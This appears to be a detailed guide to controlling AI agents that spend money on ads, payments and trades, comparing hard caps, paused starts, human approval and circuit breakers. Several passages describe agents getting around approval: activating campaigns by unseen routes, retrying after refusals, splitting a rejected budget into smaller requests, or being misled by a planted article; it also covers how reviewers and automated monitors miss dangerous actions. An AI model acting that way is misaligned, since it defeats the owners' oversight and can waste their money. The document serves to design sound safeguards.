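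A gateway can withhold activation if the platform can't. For X, the gateway would hold the only login and block the two activation tools. X says one of these tools is the only way to let a paused line item spend again, so blocking it would keep every new line item from spending.

The gateway needs a finer filter for Meta's command-line tool, because refusing every "update" command would prevent the agent from pausing a failing campaign. The gateway should let the agent set a status to paused but not to active, whether in an update or at creation. It should also use a list of permitted commands, because a list of forbidden ones soon becomes outdated as tools are added. For example, an earlier version of X's documentation listed 23 tools, and the current one lists 74.

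| Connection | How new items start | How an agent activates them | Withholding activation alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's command-line tool | Paused, unless the command specifies active | The general update command | A gateway that reads the whole command |
| Meta's ads server | Paused | A separate tool | Possibly Meta's rules; otherwise a gateway |
| X's ads server | Always paused | Separate tools | A gateway |
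| Google's ads server | It can't create any | It can't | Not needed |

### The retailer's mistake, at creation and on a live campaign

Suppose the retailer has 19 campaigns running and the agent creates a twentieth with the mistaken $5,000 budget. The new campaign starts paused, so the account keeps spending $950 a day. If the agent can't activate campaigns, the mistake costs nothing until a person approves it, and the chance of catching it first depends on how well that person reviews the campaign. If the agent can activate campaigns, it may activate this one a second later, and the pause won't prevent the overspending.

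Suppose all 20 campaigns are running and the agent raises one budget from $50 to $5,000. The change takes effect without a pause, and Meta's checks don't stop it either. Meta's *Best Practices* says that changes to bids, budgets and schedules don't affect an ad's review status.

When the agent edits a campaign, it is better for the gateway to hold the change than to pause the campaign. The gateway records the proposed $5,000 budget, the campaign keeps running at $50, and a person accepts or rejects the proposal. Pausing the campaign for review would be safe, but at the retailer's usual results each campaign earns about $25 a day after advertising costs, so pausing all 20 for a day would lose $500. If Meta's rule on budgets above a limit works as Pipeboard describes, a $200 limit would stop the mistake in both versions without involving anyone.

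### Changes that a paused start doesn't cover

A raised budget is only one of the ways an agent can waste money without creating a campaign:

- **Changed targeting.** The agent can point a live ad set at the wrong country. It can also add people to a customer list that live ad sets already use, which changes who sees the ads without any edit to the ads themselves. Meta reviews an ad again after a change of targeting, but it checks for breaches of its advertising policies, not for wasted money.
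- **Changed dates.** A campaign that should have ended on Sunday keeps spending if the agent moves its end date.
- **Old campaigns.** An account collects paused campaigns, such as last year's sale at $2,000 a day with a discount code that no longer works. Activating one takes a single command. A rule against setting high budgets might not catch it, because the agent sets no budget.
- **Slow waste after a sound launch.** A person approves a correct $50 campaign, and a week later the product sells out. The ads can still cost $1,500 over 30 days.

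Withholding activation covers old campaigns as well as new ones. Archiving the old ones may not help, because Meta's documentation is inconsistent. In one guide, Meta says that setting an archived campaign to active restores it, whereas Meta's *Manage Your Ad Object's Status* lists deletion as the only change allowed. An owner who wants to be certain can delete campaigns that nobody will use again.

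An end date that the agent can't extend limits the slow waste. If the retailer's campaigns end after 14 days unless a person renews them, advertising the sold-out product costs about $700 at most.

### Read-only access and dry runs

Read-only access removes the problem because the agent can't create drafts. Google describes the current release of its official ads server as read-only, with three tools that list accounts, run searches and show what data is available. An agent can use it to find a campaign that deserves a larger budget, but a person has to enter the new figure.

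That limit applies only to the server, so the agent may still be able to change the account. Google recommends pairing the server with its Developer Assistant, which can write scripts that change an account. If the agent can also run code and read the server's stored login, it could probably run such a script itself. The owner should connect the server through a Google Ads user with read-only access, so that no program can use the login to change anything.

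A dry run checks a command without carrying it out. Meta's command-line tool offers one for creating and updating campaigns. It would catch a malformed command, such as one that sets both a daily and a lifetime budget, but not the retailer's mistake, because $5,000 is a valid budget. A dry run also leaves nothing in the account for a person to inspect, and the real command the agent sends afterwards may differ from the one it tested. Dry runs are more useful for changes to live campaigns, where no draft exists. The agent can test a budget change and pass the exact command to a person, who then runs it.

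### Preparing and releasing payments

Businesses have long separated preparing a payment from releasing it. One employee enters the payee and the amount, and the bank holds the payment until a second employee releases it with a different login. An agent can take the first role, for example by reading an invoice and preparing a $300 payment for the owner to release.

For this to work, the person who releases the payment should see the payee and amount that the bank has stored, not the agent's description of them. Any change to the payment after it is prepared should cancel the release, for the same reason that a reviewed campaign shouldn't change before activation. As with a human reset, the agent must not have access to the confirmation step.

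Wallets usually have no draft state, but the owner can create one by requiring two keys for every transfer. The agent signs with its key, and nothing moves until the owner signs with the other. This is secure but impractical for an agent that makes hundreds of small payments a day. Such an agent could have a small wallet of its own, which the owner refills by hand.

Prepared trades go out of date quickly. If an agent prepares an order for 100 shares at $100 and the owner releases it five hours later, when the price is $104, the order costs $400 more than planned. It should therefore include a maximum price and an expiry time. Advertising drafts go out of date more slowly, but the discount or stock level may also be wrong by the time someone activates the campaign.

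### Delay and forgotten drafts

Waiting for a person costs the retailer about $25 for each day that a sound campaign stays paused. An unreviewed $5,000 budget would waste $4,950 in its first day. If the reviewer always catches the mistake, a one-day wait for every launch therefore pays for itself when more than about one launch in 200 contains it:

$25 ÷ $4,950 = 0.5%

If a $1,500 breaker already limits the overspend to $2,090, the figure rises to 1.2%, or about one launch in 84. Neither figure includes the reviewer's time. The delay matters much more for a two-day sale, because waiting a day loses half the campaign.

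Part of the wait may be unavoidable because Meta also reviews the ad. According to Meta, an ad that is paused when it enters review stays paused afterward, so the retailer can check the ad while Meta reviews it.

Drafts that nobody activates also lose money, though less visibly. One problem Pipeboard covers for users of Meta's server is "The ads were created but are not running," which happens because Meta creates every ad paused. Someone can also activate the campaign and forget the ad set inside it, so the campaign looks active but shows no ads. A forgotten campaign loses the retailer about $750 in profit over 30 days.

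An agent that counts only running campaigns may create duplicate drafts. If it is told to keep 20 campaigns running and counts only 19, it may create another paused draft every morning. After a week the account has seven identical drafts, and a person who activates them all will spend $350 a day instead of $50. The agent should check for existing drafts before creating one.

Each draft also needs a named person to review it, a reminder after a day and a date when the software deletes it. The activity log helps confirm that the arrangement is working. Meta's *Ads MCP Server* (2026) describes a log of changes to the ad account that matches the campaign history in Ads Manager, the website where advertisers run campaigns. If the log records an activation that no reviewer remembers making, the agent has probably found a way to activate campaigns itself.

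## Human approval before launch

If the agent can't activate campaigns, a person has to do it, but that person may approve a $5,000 budget without noticing that it should be $50. Meta's command-line tool takes budgets in cents, so the mistake appears as 500000 instead of 5000, and a reviewer who sees only the command has to remember the unit and spot the two extra zeros. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of incidents with agents and users' files and linked 31 of them to approval prompts that showed a command without its effect.

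### What the approver needs to see

A request should describe the change in terms that a person can judge. For the retailer's mistake, assuming the campaign runs on Google, it might look like this:

| Part of the request | What it shows |
|---|---|
| Action | Raise the daily budget of the "Winter coats" campaign |
| Change | From $50 to $5,000, 100 times the present budget |
| Effect on the account | Daily budgets rise from $1,000 to $5,950 in total |
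| Worst case | $10,000 in one day, $152,000 in a month |
| Approver | The shop's owner, by name |
| Expiry | 5 p.m. today |
| Binding | Any change to the campaign or the request cancels the approval |

The present budget is the most important line in the approval request, because without it a reviewer might find a $5,000 budget plausible and miss that it is a hundredfold increase. Software should fill in each line from the account and the pending command, not from the agent's description.

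The expiry keeps the agent from acting on an approval after the reason for it has passed. If the owner approves a higher budget for a weekend sale and the agent applies it on Monday, the owner pays to advertise a sale that has ended. The binding stops the agent from getting approval for one action and carrying out another. Google applies the same principle to ad content. According to its *Learn the ad approval process*, if someone edits an approved ad, it goes back for review and can't run until Google approves it again.

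The campaign-planning tool AdCrunch ties each approval to the revision of the plan that the approver read. If someone adds a line afterwards, the plan returns to draft. However, AdCrunch accepts approvals of unfinished plans and plans with no spending limit, and leaves those checks to a later step, so an approver can't assume that the software has already checked the amounts.

### Signed approvals

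Schrock (2026), in *Authorization Receipts for High-Risk Agent Actions*, proposes to enforce the binding with cryptography. For a payment, the process works like this:

1. Software writes out the payment in a fixed format, including the payee, the amount and the agent that proposed it.
2. The software calculates a hash of this text, a short code that changes if any part of the text changes.
3. The approver's device displays a description generated from the same text. The approver then signs the hash together with an expiry time, the system that may act on the approval, and a one-time code. In the recommended version, the signing key stays on the device and works only with a fingerprint, face scan or PIN.
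4. Before paying, the executing system recalculates the hash and checks the signature, the expiry time and the current spending policy. It also checks that nobody has already used the approval.

If an agent gets approval for $300 and then submits $3,000, the hashes of the two requests don't match and the system refuses the payment. The agent can't approve its own request, and a policy can require several people to sign. In Schrock's sample, a $2.4 million wire transfer needs two approvers, each with 15 minutes to sign. If the system can't check something it needs, such as the current policy, it must not treat the approval as valid.

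The sample doesn't record the account's state before the action. That is fine for a payment, but an advertiser should include the campaign's current budget in the signed text and have the gateway check it again before making the change. Otherwise, if a colleague cuts the budget from $50 to $10 because stock is running out, an earlier approval to raise it to $60 would still go through.

Schrock acknowledges that a signature also can't show that the approver understood the request. In the strongest version, the system that carries out the action must check the approval itself. For ads, that system would be Google's or Meta's. An advertiser could check approvals at its own gateway instead, but an agent with another route into the account could bypass it.

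This document, like Saha's protocol, is an Internet-Draft and not a standard. The eleventh numbered revision dates from August 2026 and expires on 10 February 2027. Schrock works for EMILIA Protocol, the company whose format it describes. Internet-Drafts often fail to become standards, and *CHEQ*, another draft about having people confirm agents' decisions, has already expired.

### The Ad Context Protocol

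The Ad Context Protocol (AdCP) is an open standard that lets agents buy advertising from different sellers in the same way. AgenticAdvertising.Org, a trade association awaiting nonprofit status, runs the project.

AdCP includes a governance agent, software that compares a purchase with the advertiser's plan. The buying agent can request a check before it contacts a seller. The seller can request another just before it carries out the order, so a purchase may still get checked if the buying agent skips its own check. AdCP lists four possible results: approved, denied, approved with conditions, and escalated, which halts the purchase until a person reviews it. Some of the protocol's other documentation omits escalation, so a developer should confirm that the version in use supports it.

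Approval doesn't reserve money. According to AdCP, the plan's budget goes down only when someone reports the outcome of the purchase. Several requests made at once could therefore exceed the budget together, unless the governance agent keeps its own reservations.

The protocol's rules on mandatory human review concern legal risk more than money. The software library *adcp* (2026) lists fair housing, fair lending, fair employment and pharmaceutical advertising, along with uses that the EU's AI Act classes as high-risk. None of these would cover a retailer that spends $5,000 a day on coats, so the retailer would need its own rule.

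Sellers may also require approval. According to AdExchanger's *Why Your First AdCP Project Is Probably Going To Fail*, a purchase can stay pending for hours or days. The industry body IAB Tech Lab offers publishers a selling agent with a similar step. In the sample settings in the lab's *Approval & Human-in-the-Loop*, a pending approval expires after 24 hours. These reviews protect the publisher, which has little reason to reject an order because the advertiser is spending too much.

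### Choosing what needs approval

Sending every action to a person wastes time on trivial ones. Schrock's draft lists reasons for an agent to consult a person, including a large amount, an action it can't undo, an unfamiliar payee and doubt about its own judgment. The last is a weak safeguard because agents tend to be overconfident, as Lin and colleagues found with spending on tasks that were likely to fail. The gateway should therefore decide when to ask, using facts it can check. The retailer might use these rules, with any entry in the last column enough to require approval:

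| What the gateway checks | Runs without approval | Needs approval |
|---|---|---|
| Amount | Adds up to $25 a day | Adds more than $25 a day |
| Reversibility | The owner can stop it within the day | A non-refundable order |
| Novelty | Products, countries and payees used before | The first use of any of these |
| Running total | Daily budgets add up to $1,200 or less | Daily budgets would exceed $1,200 |

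The reversibility rule is based on how quickly the owner can stop the spending, because a rule based on whether the owner could get the money back would require approval for every campaign.

The running total catches increases that look harmless separately. Suppose the agent raises the budgets of all 20 campaigns by 20% five times over several weeks. It makes 100 requests, and none adds more than $21 a day. Each campaign's budget grows from $50 to $124 a day, and the account's total from $1,000 to $2,488. At that level, the account would spend about $44,650 more than planned over 30 days. The owner might well have approved all 100 requests, but would probably have refused the same increase in a single request.

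Under the running-total rule, the first 20 increases bring the account to exactly $1,200, and the 21st needs approval. The request should show both the latest $12 increase and the total increase since the owner last set the plan, from $1,000 to $1,212. The starting figure should change only when the owner deliberately sets a new plan, because if each small approval reset it, the next increase would look small too.

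The same rule helps when an agent tries to get around a refusal. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, one interviewee refused several requests and then saw the agent try another approach. An agent that can't get a $5,000 campaign approved might propose ten at $500 instead, and an approver who saw the total would notice.

### The reviewer's time

Suppose the retailer's agent makes 40 requests a day:

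| Requests reviewed | Time for each | Total |
|---|---|---|
| All 40 | 30 seconds | 20 minutes |
| All 40 | 3 minutes | 2 hours |
| Only 6 | 3 minutes | 18 minutes |

A person can read a request in 30 seconds. In three minutes, they can also open the draft, look at the ad, follow its link and compare the budget with the plan. If the rules require review of only six of the 40 requests, the retailer spends 18 minutes on these longer reviews, compared with 20 minutes for a quick look at all 40. Reviewing all 40 would also interrupt someone every 12 minutes, on average, during an eight-hour day.

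The other 34 requests go ahead without review, but the running total caps their combined increase in daily budgets at $200, after which the gateway requires a person's approval.

Reviewers may not spend even 30 seconds on each request. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes an experiment in which people who approved each of 18 actions spent an average of 142 seconds in total, or about eight seconds per action. At that pace, 40 requests take just over five minutes. The owner of a busy shop is probably more likely to skim the requests than to spend two hours on them.

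### How well people review

Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, approve 97% of its permission prompts, according to the company's post *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). An earlier post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93%. These rates don't by themselves show carelessness, because most requests may be sound. If only one request in 100 is bad, a perfect reviewer approves 99%.

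Measuring how carelessly people approve requests requires planting bad ones and counting how many they catch. Anthropic had a research vendor do this with 1,053 paid testers working on coding tasks in a test environment. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced one permission prompt with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, which suggests that people pay less attention as prompts repeat.

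Auto mode, in which a separate model reviews the agent's actions, blocked 89% of the same commands. The reviewing model receives the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't influence its decision. Anthropic used these results to justify making auto mode the default. The testers had none of their own work at risk, so they may have been less careful than people protecting their own money. Auto mode did worse on subtler cases in an earlier Anthropic test, missing 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond what the user had asked for. Anthropic says auto mode shouldn't replace careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure.

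Yan's experiment is closer to everyday spending. In it, 113 participants from outside the software industry supervised a simulated agent that took 11 actions its task required and seven that went beyond it. Participants who had to approve or reject each action blocked 59.6% of the unrequested ones. About a third of them approved a $25 airport lounge pass, and about a third approved $12 of travel insurance, neither of which the task required. Some may have wanted the insurance, so these approvals may not all have been mistakes.

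The other two groups in Yan's experiment saw fewer prompts but didn't review them better. In one, a model approved eight routine actions and left ten to the participant, including all seven unrequested ones, of which this group blocked 53.9%. In the other, participants first set rules for categories such as spending money, and usually chose "ask me". They then approved 67% of the unrequested actions they saw, compared with 40% for people who reviewed everything. This comparison is less reliable because each person's rules determined which prompts they saw, and Yan recruited some of this group later. But it suggests that cutting the retailer's 40 requests to six may not get each one three minutes of attention.

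The content of the prompt seems to help more. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tested four kinds of prompt on 80 volunteers. Each volunteer used one kind and judged 12 requests, half of which broke the user's instructions.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Sound requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
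| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Details, the user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, with the consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers more of the facts. The further gain from stating the consequence could be due to chance, since each group had only 20 people. Half the requests in the study were unsafe, which probably kept the volunteers more alert than a shopkeeper who sees one bad request a month.

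These figures give the retailer a rough target. With the best prompt, the volunteers refused about 76% of unsafe requests in roughly half a minute each. If the retailer's rules send 90% of bad requests to review, the reviewer has to catch 84% of those to do as well overall:

0.758 ÷ 0.90 = 0.84

None of these experiments tested whether people reach 84% when they have three minutes.

Another option is to ask people to approve plans instead of single actions. Users of Claude Code reject 39% of the plans it presents, compared with 3% of its permission prompts. The difference may arise because plans contain more to disagree with, but people do seem to engage with them. The retailer could approve a monthly plan that fixes the products, budgets and end dates, and have the gateway require approval only for actions outside it. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026)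 notes that some existing agents ask for approval at this level.

Attackers may also try to wear reviewers down or show them harmless-looking summaries, according to Google DeepMind work cited in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). A sudden flood of requests should therefore halt the agent. Auto mode similarly returns to manual approval after three blocked actions in a row or 20 in a session.

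### Citigroup's $444 billion order

On 2 May 2022, a trader at Citigroup's London brokerage made a mistake much like the retailer's. The trader wanted to sell $58 million of shares but typed 58 million in the quantity field instead of the value field, according to the *Final Notice* (2024) from Britain's Financial Conduct Authority. The system treated this as 58 million units of a share index and created an order to sell $444 billion of shares in 349 companies.

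The trader checked the size, but a data feed was down and the system used a price of −1 instead of the index price of $7,684.40. So the field the trader relied on showed −58,000,000, which looked right. Other fields showed the correct total.

A pop-up then listed 711 warnings, but only the first 18 were visible without scrolling. The trader overrode most of them with a single click, without reading the full list. One of these warnings was about the order's total value, but it couldn't show the amount because of the missing data.

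The trader couldn't override the hard blocks, which refused any sale of more than $2 billion or 200 million shares in a single company and stopped $248 billion of the order. A final confirmation screen showed that about $196 billion remained, and the trader clicked "OK". Later controls stopped or suspended most of the rest, but the firm had sold $1.4 billion of shares when the trader cancelled the order, 14 minutes after placing it. Citigroup lost $48 million. The FCA fined it £27.8 million, and the Prudential Regulation Authority fined it another £33.9 million (*Final Notice*, 2024).

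According to the FCA, a hard limit on the order's total value would have stopped the entire order. Citigroup's New York desk had used such a limit since 2013, set at $4 billion at the time of the error. The London desk had only a warning at $100 million.

The trader was also reviewing their own entry and expected to see 58 million. A second person might have questioned the $196 billion on the final screen, although the experiments on approval give limited reason to expect that. The retailer can avoid the worst of these errors with a hard cap on budgets and a rule that the gateway refuses any request whose total it can't calculate.

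### What only a person can judge

Approval is still the only one of the three controls that lets a person judge the purpose and content of an action before any money moves. A hard cap or a breaker counts a $50 campaign as $50, whatever the ad says. Creating the campaign paused gives someone time to look at it, but that person has to judge whether it is any good.

Suppose the agent writes an ad that offers a $60 jacket for $6. The campaign costs $50 a day and stays within every limit. If it brings 40 orders and the shop honours them, the retailer loses $2,160 in revenue, none of which appears in the advertising account. An ad might also make a false health claim, or promote a product that the owner decided yesterday to discontinue. A reviewer who knows the business can spot any of these errors in a minute. The pricing error wouldn't show up in the cost per result even after launch, because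 the ad would appear to be selling unusually well.

A model can do some of this work, such as comparing the price in the ad with the price in the shop. But it can't account for a decision that the owner hasn't written down. The retailer's six daily reviews should therefore include cheap campaigns with new text or new products. A $50 ad that nobody has seen needs the three-minute review more than a $30 increase for an ad that has sold coats all winter.

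## Comparing the layers and combining them

No single control covers every mistake, so an owner has to combine them. The table compares four controls across seven kinds of failure. "Prevents" means that the control, if it works, stops the failure before it costs anything. "Limits" means that it reduces the loss or stops only some cases. Approval and a paused start prevent a failure only if a person checks the item and notices the problem, and the agent cannot activate the item itself.

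| Failure | Hard cap | Pre-launch approval | Paused start | Latched breaker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong budget at creation | Prevents | Prevents | Prevents | Limits |
| Wrong budget on a live campaign | Prevents | Prevents | Misses | Limits |
| Wrong content or audience | Misses | Prevents | Prevents for new ads, misses live edits | Misses |
| Slow waste below the threshold | Limits | Misses | Misses | Misses |
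| Retry loop | Limits | Limits | Limits | Limits |
| Misled agent | Limits | Limits | Limits | Limits |
| Many small commitments across accounts | Prevents if the accounts share it, otherwise misses | Misses | Misses | Limits if the accounts share it, otherwise misses |

Slow waste begins after approval, and a monthly cap or an end date only limits it. A breaker could respond to the waste itself if it measured progress as well as money. In *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026), a reference design for agents that manage servers, the breaker trips when an agent's repeated repairs fail or when a change doesn't improve the problem that prompted it. The retailer could similarly halt the agent after three budget increases that brought no extra sales. Stopping early could prevent much of the waste, at least in computing. Lin and colleagues found that it saved 28% to 64% of the tokens agents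 used on failed attempts.

When an agent is stuck in a retry loop, creating campaigns in a paused state stops the duplicates from spending, but it doesn't stop paid calls or wallet payments. Approval works if each repeated purchase is large enough to require it. A person would probably question a second request for five servers, but Albergotti's $5 top-ups would have fallen below any sensible approval limit.

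A misled agent can get a risky commitment past an approver who can't check its claims. Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Unbounded Losses, Unchecked Inputs*, give an example from options trading. An agent sells a put option, which obliges it to buy 100 shares at $100 each if the option's holder chooses to sell. It also buys a put at $95 as protection and collects $1 a share overall, so the most it can lose is $400. If a planted article persuades the agent to skip the protection as a waste of money, it can lose $9,900. Both trades bet that the price will hold up, so a hurried approver may not see the difference. A spend breaker wouldn't react either, because the seller of an option receives money at the start.

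This case needs a hard cap on the most a trade can lose, calculated before the order is sent. Wang and Saxena found such a cap in only 4 of the 22 order-placing systems they scored.

### Small commitments that add up

Like the retailer's five accounts, a group of agents can overspend together while each stays within its own limit. Mohammadi (2026), in *The Irreversibility Budget*, simulated this with 50 purchasing agents that could each place orders of up to $50,000. The company's limit for unrecoverable losses was $250,000 a day. When a price alert prompted all the agents to buy at once, every order passed its own check, but the losses averaged 2.4 times the company's limit. With 1,000 agents, they reached 48 times the limit.

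With a breaker that halted all the agents when losses reached the limit, final losses were 1.03 times the limit with instant data and 2.2 times with a reporting delay as long as the rush. A shared budget that reserved money before each purchase never exceeded the limit in 300 runs. It let through all the routine orders before the rush but only 14% of the orders during it, then held up ordinary purchases until the budget renewed.

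The simulation gave the shared budget accurate estimates of how much money each order would lose. When the price alert also made the money spent on orders harder to recover, those estimates became too low, and losses exceeded the limit in 59% of runs. An owner should therefore reserve the full price of any order whose refund is uncertain.

Duplicated spending also happens outside simulations. *The Control Layer Behind Rule-Following Agents Trading Across Market Conditions* (2026) describes agents that each took part in two trading runs at once. Of the positions they opened in the second run, 31% were in the same stock and direction as one the same agent already held in the first. Anyone who checked only one run would have underestimated the exposure.

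### AllPath, with and without approval

*AllPath* (Zhang, 2026) reports on a trading agent that ran first with human approval and then without it. Zhang operated it from August 2026 on a paper account, which simulates trades at live market prices. A second account copied his real holdings but couldn't place orders.

The agent trades by written rules, such as "sell everything if the price falls below $170". Ordinary software checks market prices against these rules and carries them out. Each night a language model reviews the day and may propose changes to the rules. The model can't place orders, switch a strategy on or off, or change which trades need approval. Software also rejects a proposal if someone has edited the rules since the model read them.

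For the first two and a half weeks, Zhang had to approve every change from the nightly review. For the next five weeks, these changes took effect automatically, while changes proposed in his chats with the agent still needed his approval.

| Period | Source of proposals | Who decided | Proposals | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11–27 August | Nightly review | Zhang | 6 | 4 approved, 2 rejected |
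| 27 August–2 October | Nightly review | Software checks only | 56 | All applied |
| 27 August–2 October | Chat | Zhang | 57 | 53 approved, 1 rejected, 3 replaced by newer drafts |
| Total | | | 119 | |

A latched breaker could suspend the automatic changes. If the account had fallen by more than a set fraction from its peak, changes would have needed Zhang's approval again until he reset the breaker. Trading would have continued. The breaker never tripped, so AllPath provides no evidence of how well it would have worked.

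Approval took a median of 8.8 hours. Individual cases ranged from 11 minutes to 80.7 hours, the longest over a weekend. Automatic changes took about two minutes. Waiting overnight does little harm to a change in long-term strategy, but orders are more urgent. The agent recorded in its notes that waiting 20 to 120 minutes for approval had led to trades at prices outside its rules. In one case, a sale went through at $1,038 when the rule was to sell above $1,050.

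The software checks rejected none of the 119 proposals. Zhang rejected two of the nightly review's proposals because he thought the rise in chip stocks was temporary, a judgment that no software check was designed to make. The nightly review also found a mistake much like the retailer's. A rule limited a holding to 12, meaning 12%, but the software recorded holdings as fractions such as 0.2, so the limit had no effect until Zhang approved the correction.

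Zhang also stayed involved after approval was removed. He later deleted 11 of the 19 rules that the agent had added by itself, after a median of eight days. He doesn't treat these deletions as proof that the rules were wrong. A mistake that goes uncorrected for eight days costs nothing on a paper account, but a real payment would have gone through long before then.

These results don't show which arrangement is better, because the market and the mix of proposals both changed between the earlier period and the later one. The sample is also very small. With two rejections in six proposals, the underlying rejection rate could be anywhere from about 4% to 78%. Comparing the two sources within the later period removes the market difference but introduces another, since Zhang had probably already discussed the chat proposals he approved. A fair test would run two copies of the account over the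 same weeks, one with approval and one without, and repeat this many times. Zhang claims only that the events he reports took place.

### What two checks and a breaker save

To see how the controls combine, suppose the retailer's agent creates four new campaigns a month with the mistaken $5,000 budget. The person who approves launches misses 30% of them. A second person checks each paused campaign before activation and misses half of what the first let through. The number that start spending is:

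4 × 0.30 × 0.50 = 0.6 a month

If a breaker limits each loss to $2,090, the expected loss is 0.6 × $2,090 = $1,254 a month. Suppose that without a breaker, each mistake costs $4,950 a day and runs for three days before someone notices. The expected loss is then 0.6 × $14,850 = $8,910 a month.

| Checks by people | Monthly loss with the breaker | Monthly loss without it |
|---|---|---|
| None | $8,360 | $59,400 |
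| Approval only | $2,508 | $17,820 |
| Approval and a separate check | $1,254 | $8,910 |

With these rates, the breaker alone does slightly better than the two human checks alone. This depends on how long a mistake would run without a breaker. If someone noticed within a day, the two checks alone would bring the loss down to $2,970, far below the $8,360 with only a breaker.

With the breaker in place, the second check saves $1,254 a month. If it takes three minutes for each of six campaigns a day, it takes nine hours a month, so it is worth doing if the reviewer's time costs less than about $139 an hour. But if both reviewers read the same summary from the agent, the second may catch nothing that the first missed, and the loss would stay at $2,508 a month.

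The $200 cap on campaign budgets would block all four mistakes, so the retailer should set it first. The calculation matters more for mistakes that a cap wouldn't block, such as a plausible budget on the wrong campaign.

### When the layers fail together

Multiplying failure rates is valid only if the failures are independent. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) shows how much the result depends on that assumption. Ten safeguards that each fail one time in ten will all fail together once in ten billion times if their failures are independent, but one time in ten if they all fail for the same reason.

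Engineers who study human error in nuclear plants have a formula for cases in between. If a second check would normally fail with probability k, its chance of failing after the first has failed is:

d + (1 − d) × k

where d is the degree of dependence, from 0 for independent checks to 1 for checks that always fail together. With k at 0.5, the retailer's monthly loss with the breaker changes as follows:

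| Dependence | d | Second check misses | Monthly loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 50% | $1,254 |
| Low | 5% | 52.5% | $1,317 |
| Moderate | 14.3% | 57.1% | $1,433 |
| High | 50% | 75% | $1,881 |
| Complete | 100% | 100% | $2,508 |

Yang and Park (2026) report in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data* that the five levels come from a 1983 handbook that gave no documented basis for them. Yang and Park estimated d from the errors of students who operated a simulated reactor and got values from 20% to 100% for eight pairs of steps. Each estimate rests on only one or two cases in which both steps failed. The same student performed both steps, so the closest parallel is a shop owner who approves a campaign and then checks the draft alone. The second look will probably help that owner less than the $1,254 figure implies.

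Bringing in a colleague may not be enough. Whaley and Kelly (2012), in *Guidance on Dependence Assessment in SPAR-H*, trace linked errors to a mistaken understanding that persists from one task to the next, and warn that it can persist even across crews. If the whole team believes a report lists budgets in cents, everyone will read "5000" as $50. Whaley and Kelly say new information breaks the link. The second person should therefore open the campaign on the ad platform and compare its budget with the plan before reading the agent's summary.

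Automatic checks can also be less independent than they look. The broker tastytrade requires a trial run before an agent's order, but Wang and Saxena point out that the same agent requests the trial and then confirms the order. The two steps show only that the agent asked for the same thing twice. Using a different model as the checker may not solve the problem. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites an experiment in which coding agents using 23 models wrote 48 versions of one program, and many failed in the same ways. Simple code that compares two numbers is a better way to check a budget.

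A breaker has an advantage here because it reads what the platform charged, regardless of what the agent or the reviewers believed. However, it may share a login, a server or a settings file with the hard cap. In the trading system with the duplicated positions, one setting disabled automatic stop-losses and profit-taking from 13 to 25 August, during a technical migration. If one setting can turn off both the cap and the breaker, the owner should count them as one layer.

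Layers can also fail together for unrelated reasons. During Citigroup's mistaken order, two monitoring teams failed to warn the trader. One team's system filtered out 226 of 234 alerts about suspended orders, according to the Prudential Regulation Authority. The other team was on leave, and its replacements didn't react to 284 other alerts.

### Whether breakers can replace approvals

The argument for relying mainly on breakers is that people can't keep up with agents. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* says people can't approve every action as agents carry out longer tasks, and proposes relaxing approval for agents that prove reliable. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says people tend to trust AI systems more than they should. On this view, approving everything takes time and gives false comfort, while a breaker works at any hour.

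Critics reply that a breaker acts too late. In Mohammadi's simulation, the breaker couldn't respond until the money was gone. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) argues that a kill switch also requires someone to foresee what should trigger it, which is often impossible when an agent faces new situations. According to TechInformed, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), guidance from national cyber security agencies, calls for human approval of actions that are high-impact or hard to reverse. *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent* (2026) found that 36% of the agent workflows it examined already included human approval, mostly before destructive, financial or external actions.

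The table supports the first side on wrong budgets and retry loops. A breaker limits the loss in both cases, and it can save more money than reviewers do because they are unreliable. But a breaker doesn't prevent errors, and it doesn't detect wrong content at all, so if the retailer replaced every approval with a breaker, the $6 jacket would go on sale.

The critics are right about large single payments, but irreversibility alone is a poor test for what needs approval. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for fully undoing an action: a record of the earlier state, the ability to restore it without anyone else's help, and no outsider who has seen or acted on the change. Any ad that has run fails the last condition, so this test would also require a person to approve every $50 campaign.

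A better test is how much one action can lose before the breaker stops it. If the owner can bear that loss, a breaker and a hard cap are enough to protect the money, and people can spend their time on content. If not, a breaker can't help, and the action needs a lower cap or a person's approval. Approval shouldn't be the only protection, since a person can approve the $9,900 options trade by mistake.

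### Three configurations

The table applies this test to three businesses. The amounts are illustrative.

| | Small reversible budget | Large advertising account | Irreversible payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal activity | 3 campaigns, $30 a day in total | 200 campaigns, $50,000 a day in total | 20 supplier invoices a week, about $2,000 each |
| Hard caps | $10 a day per campaign; $300 prepaid | $1,000 a day per campaign; $60,000 a day across all accounts | $5,000 per payment; approved payees only |
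| Paused start | New text or products | Every new campaign | Every payment |
| Approval | New text or products | New content; increases beyond the monthly plan | Every payment; a second person for new bank details |
| Breaker | $45 a day | One per account and one on the total | Halts all payments after a duplicate or three refusals |
| Reset | The owner | On-call staff for campaigns that match the plan; a manager for the rest | Two people |

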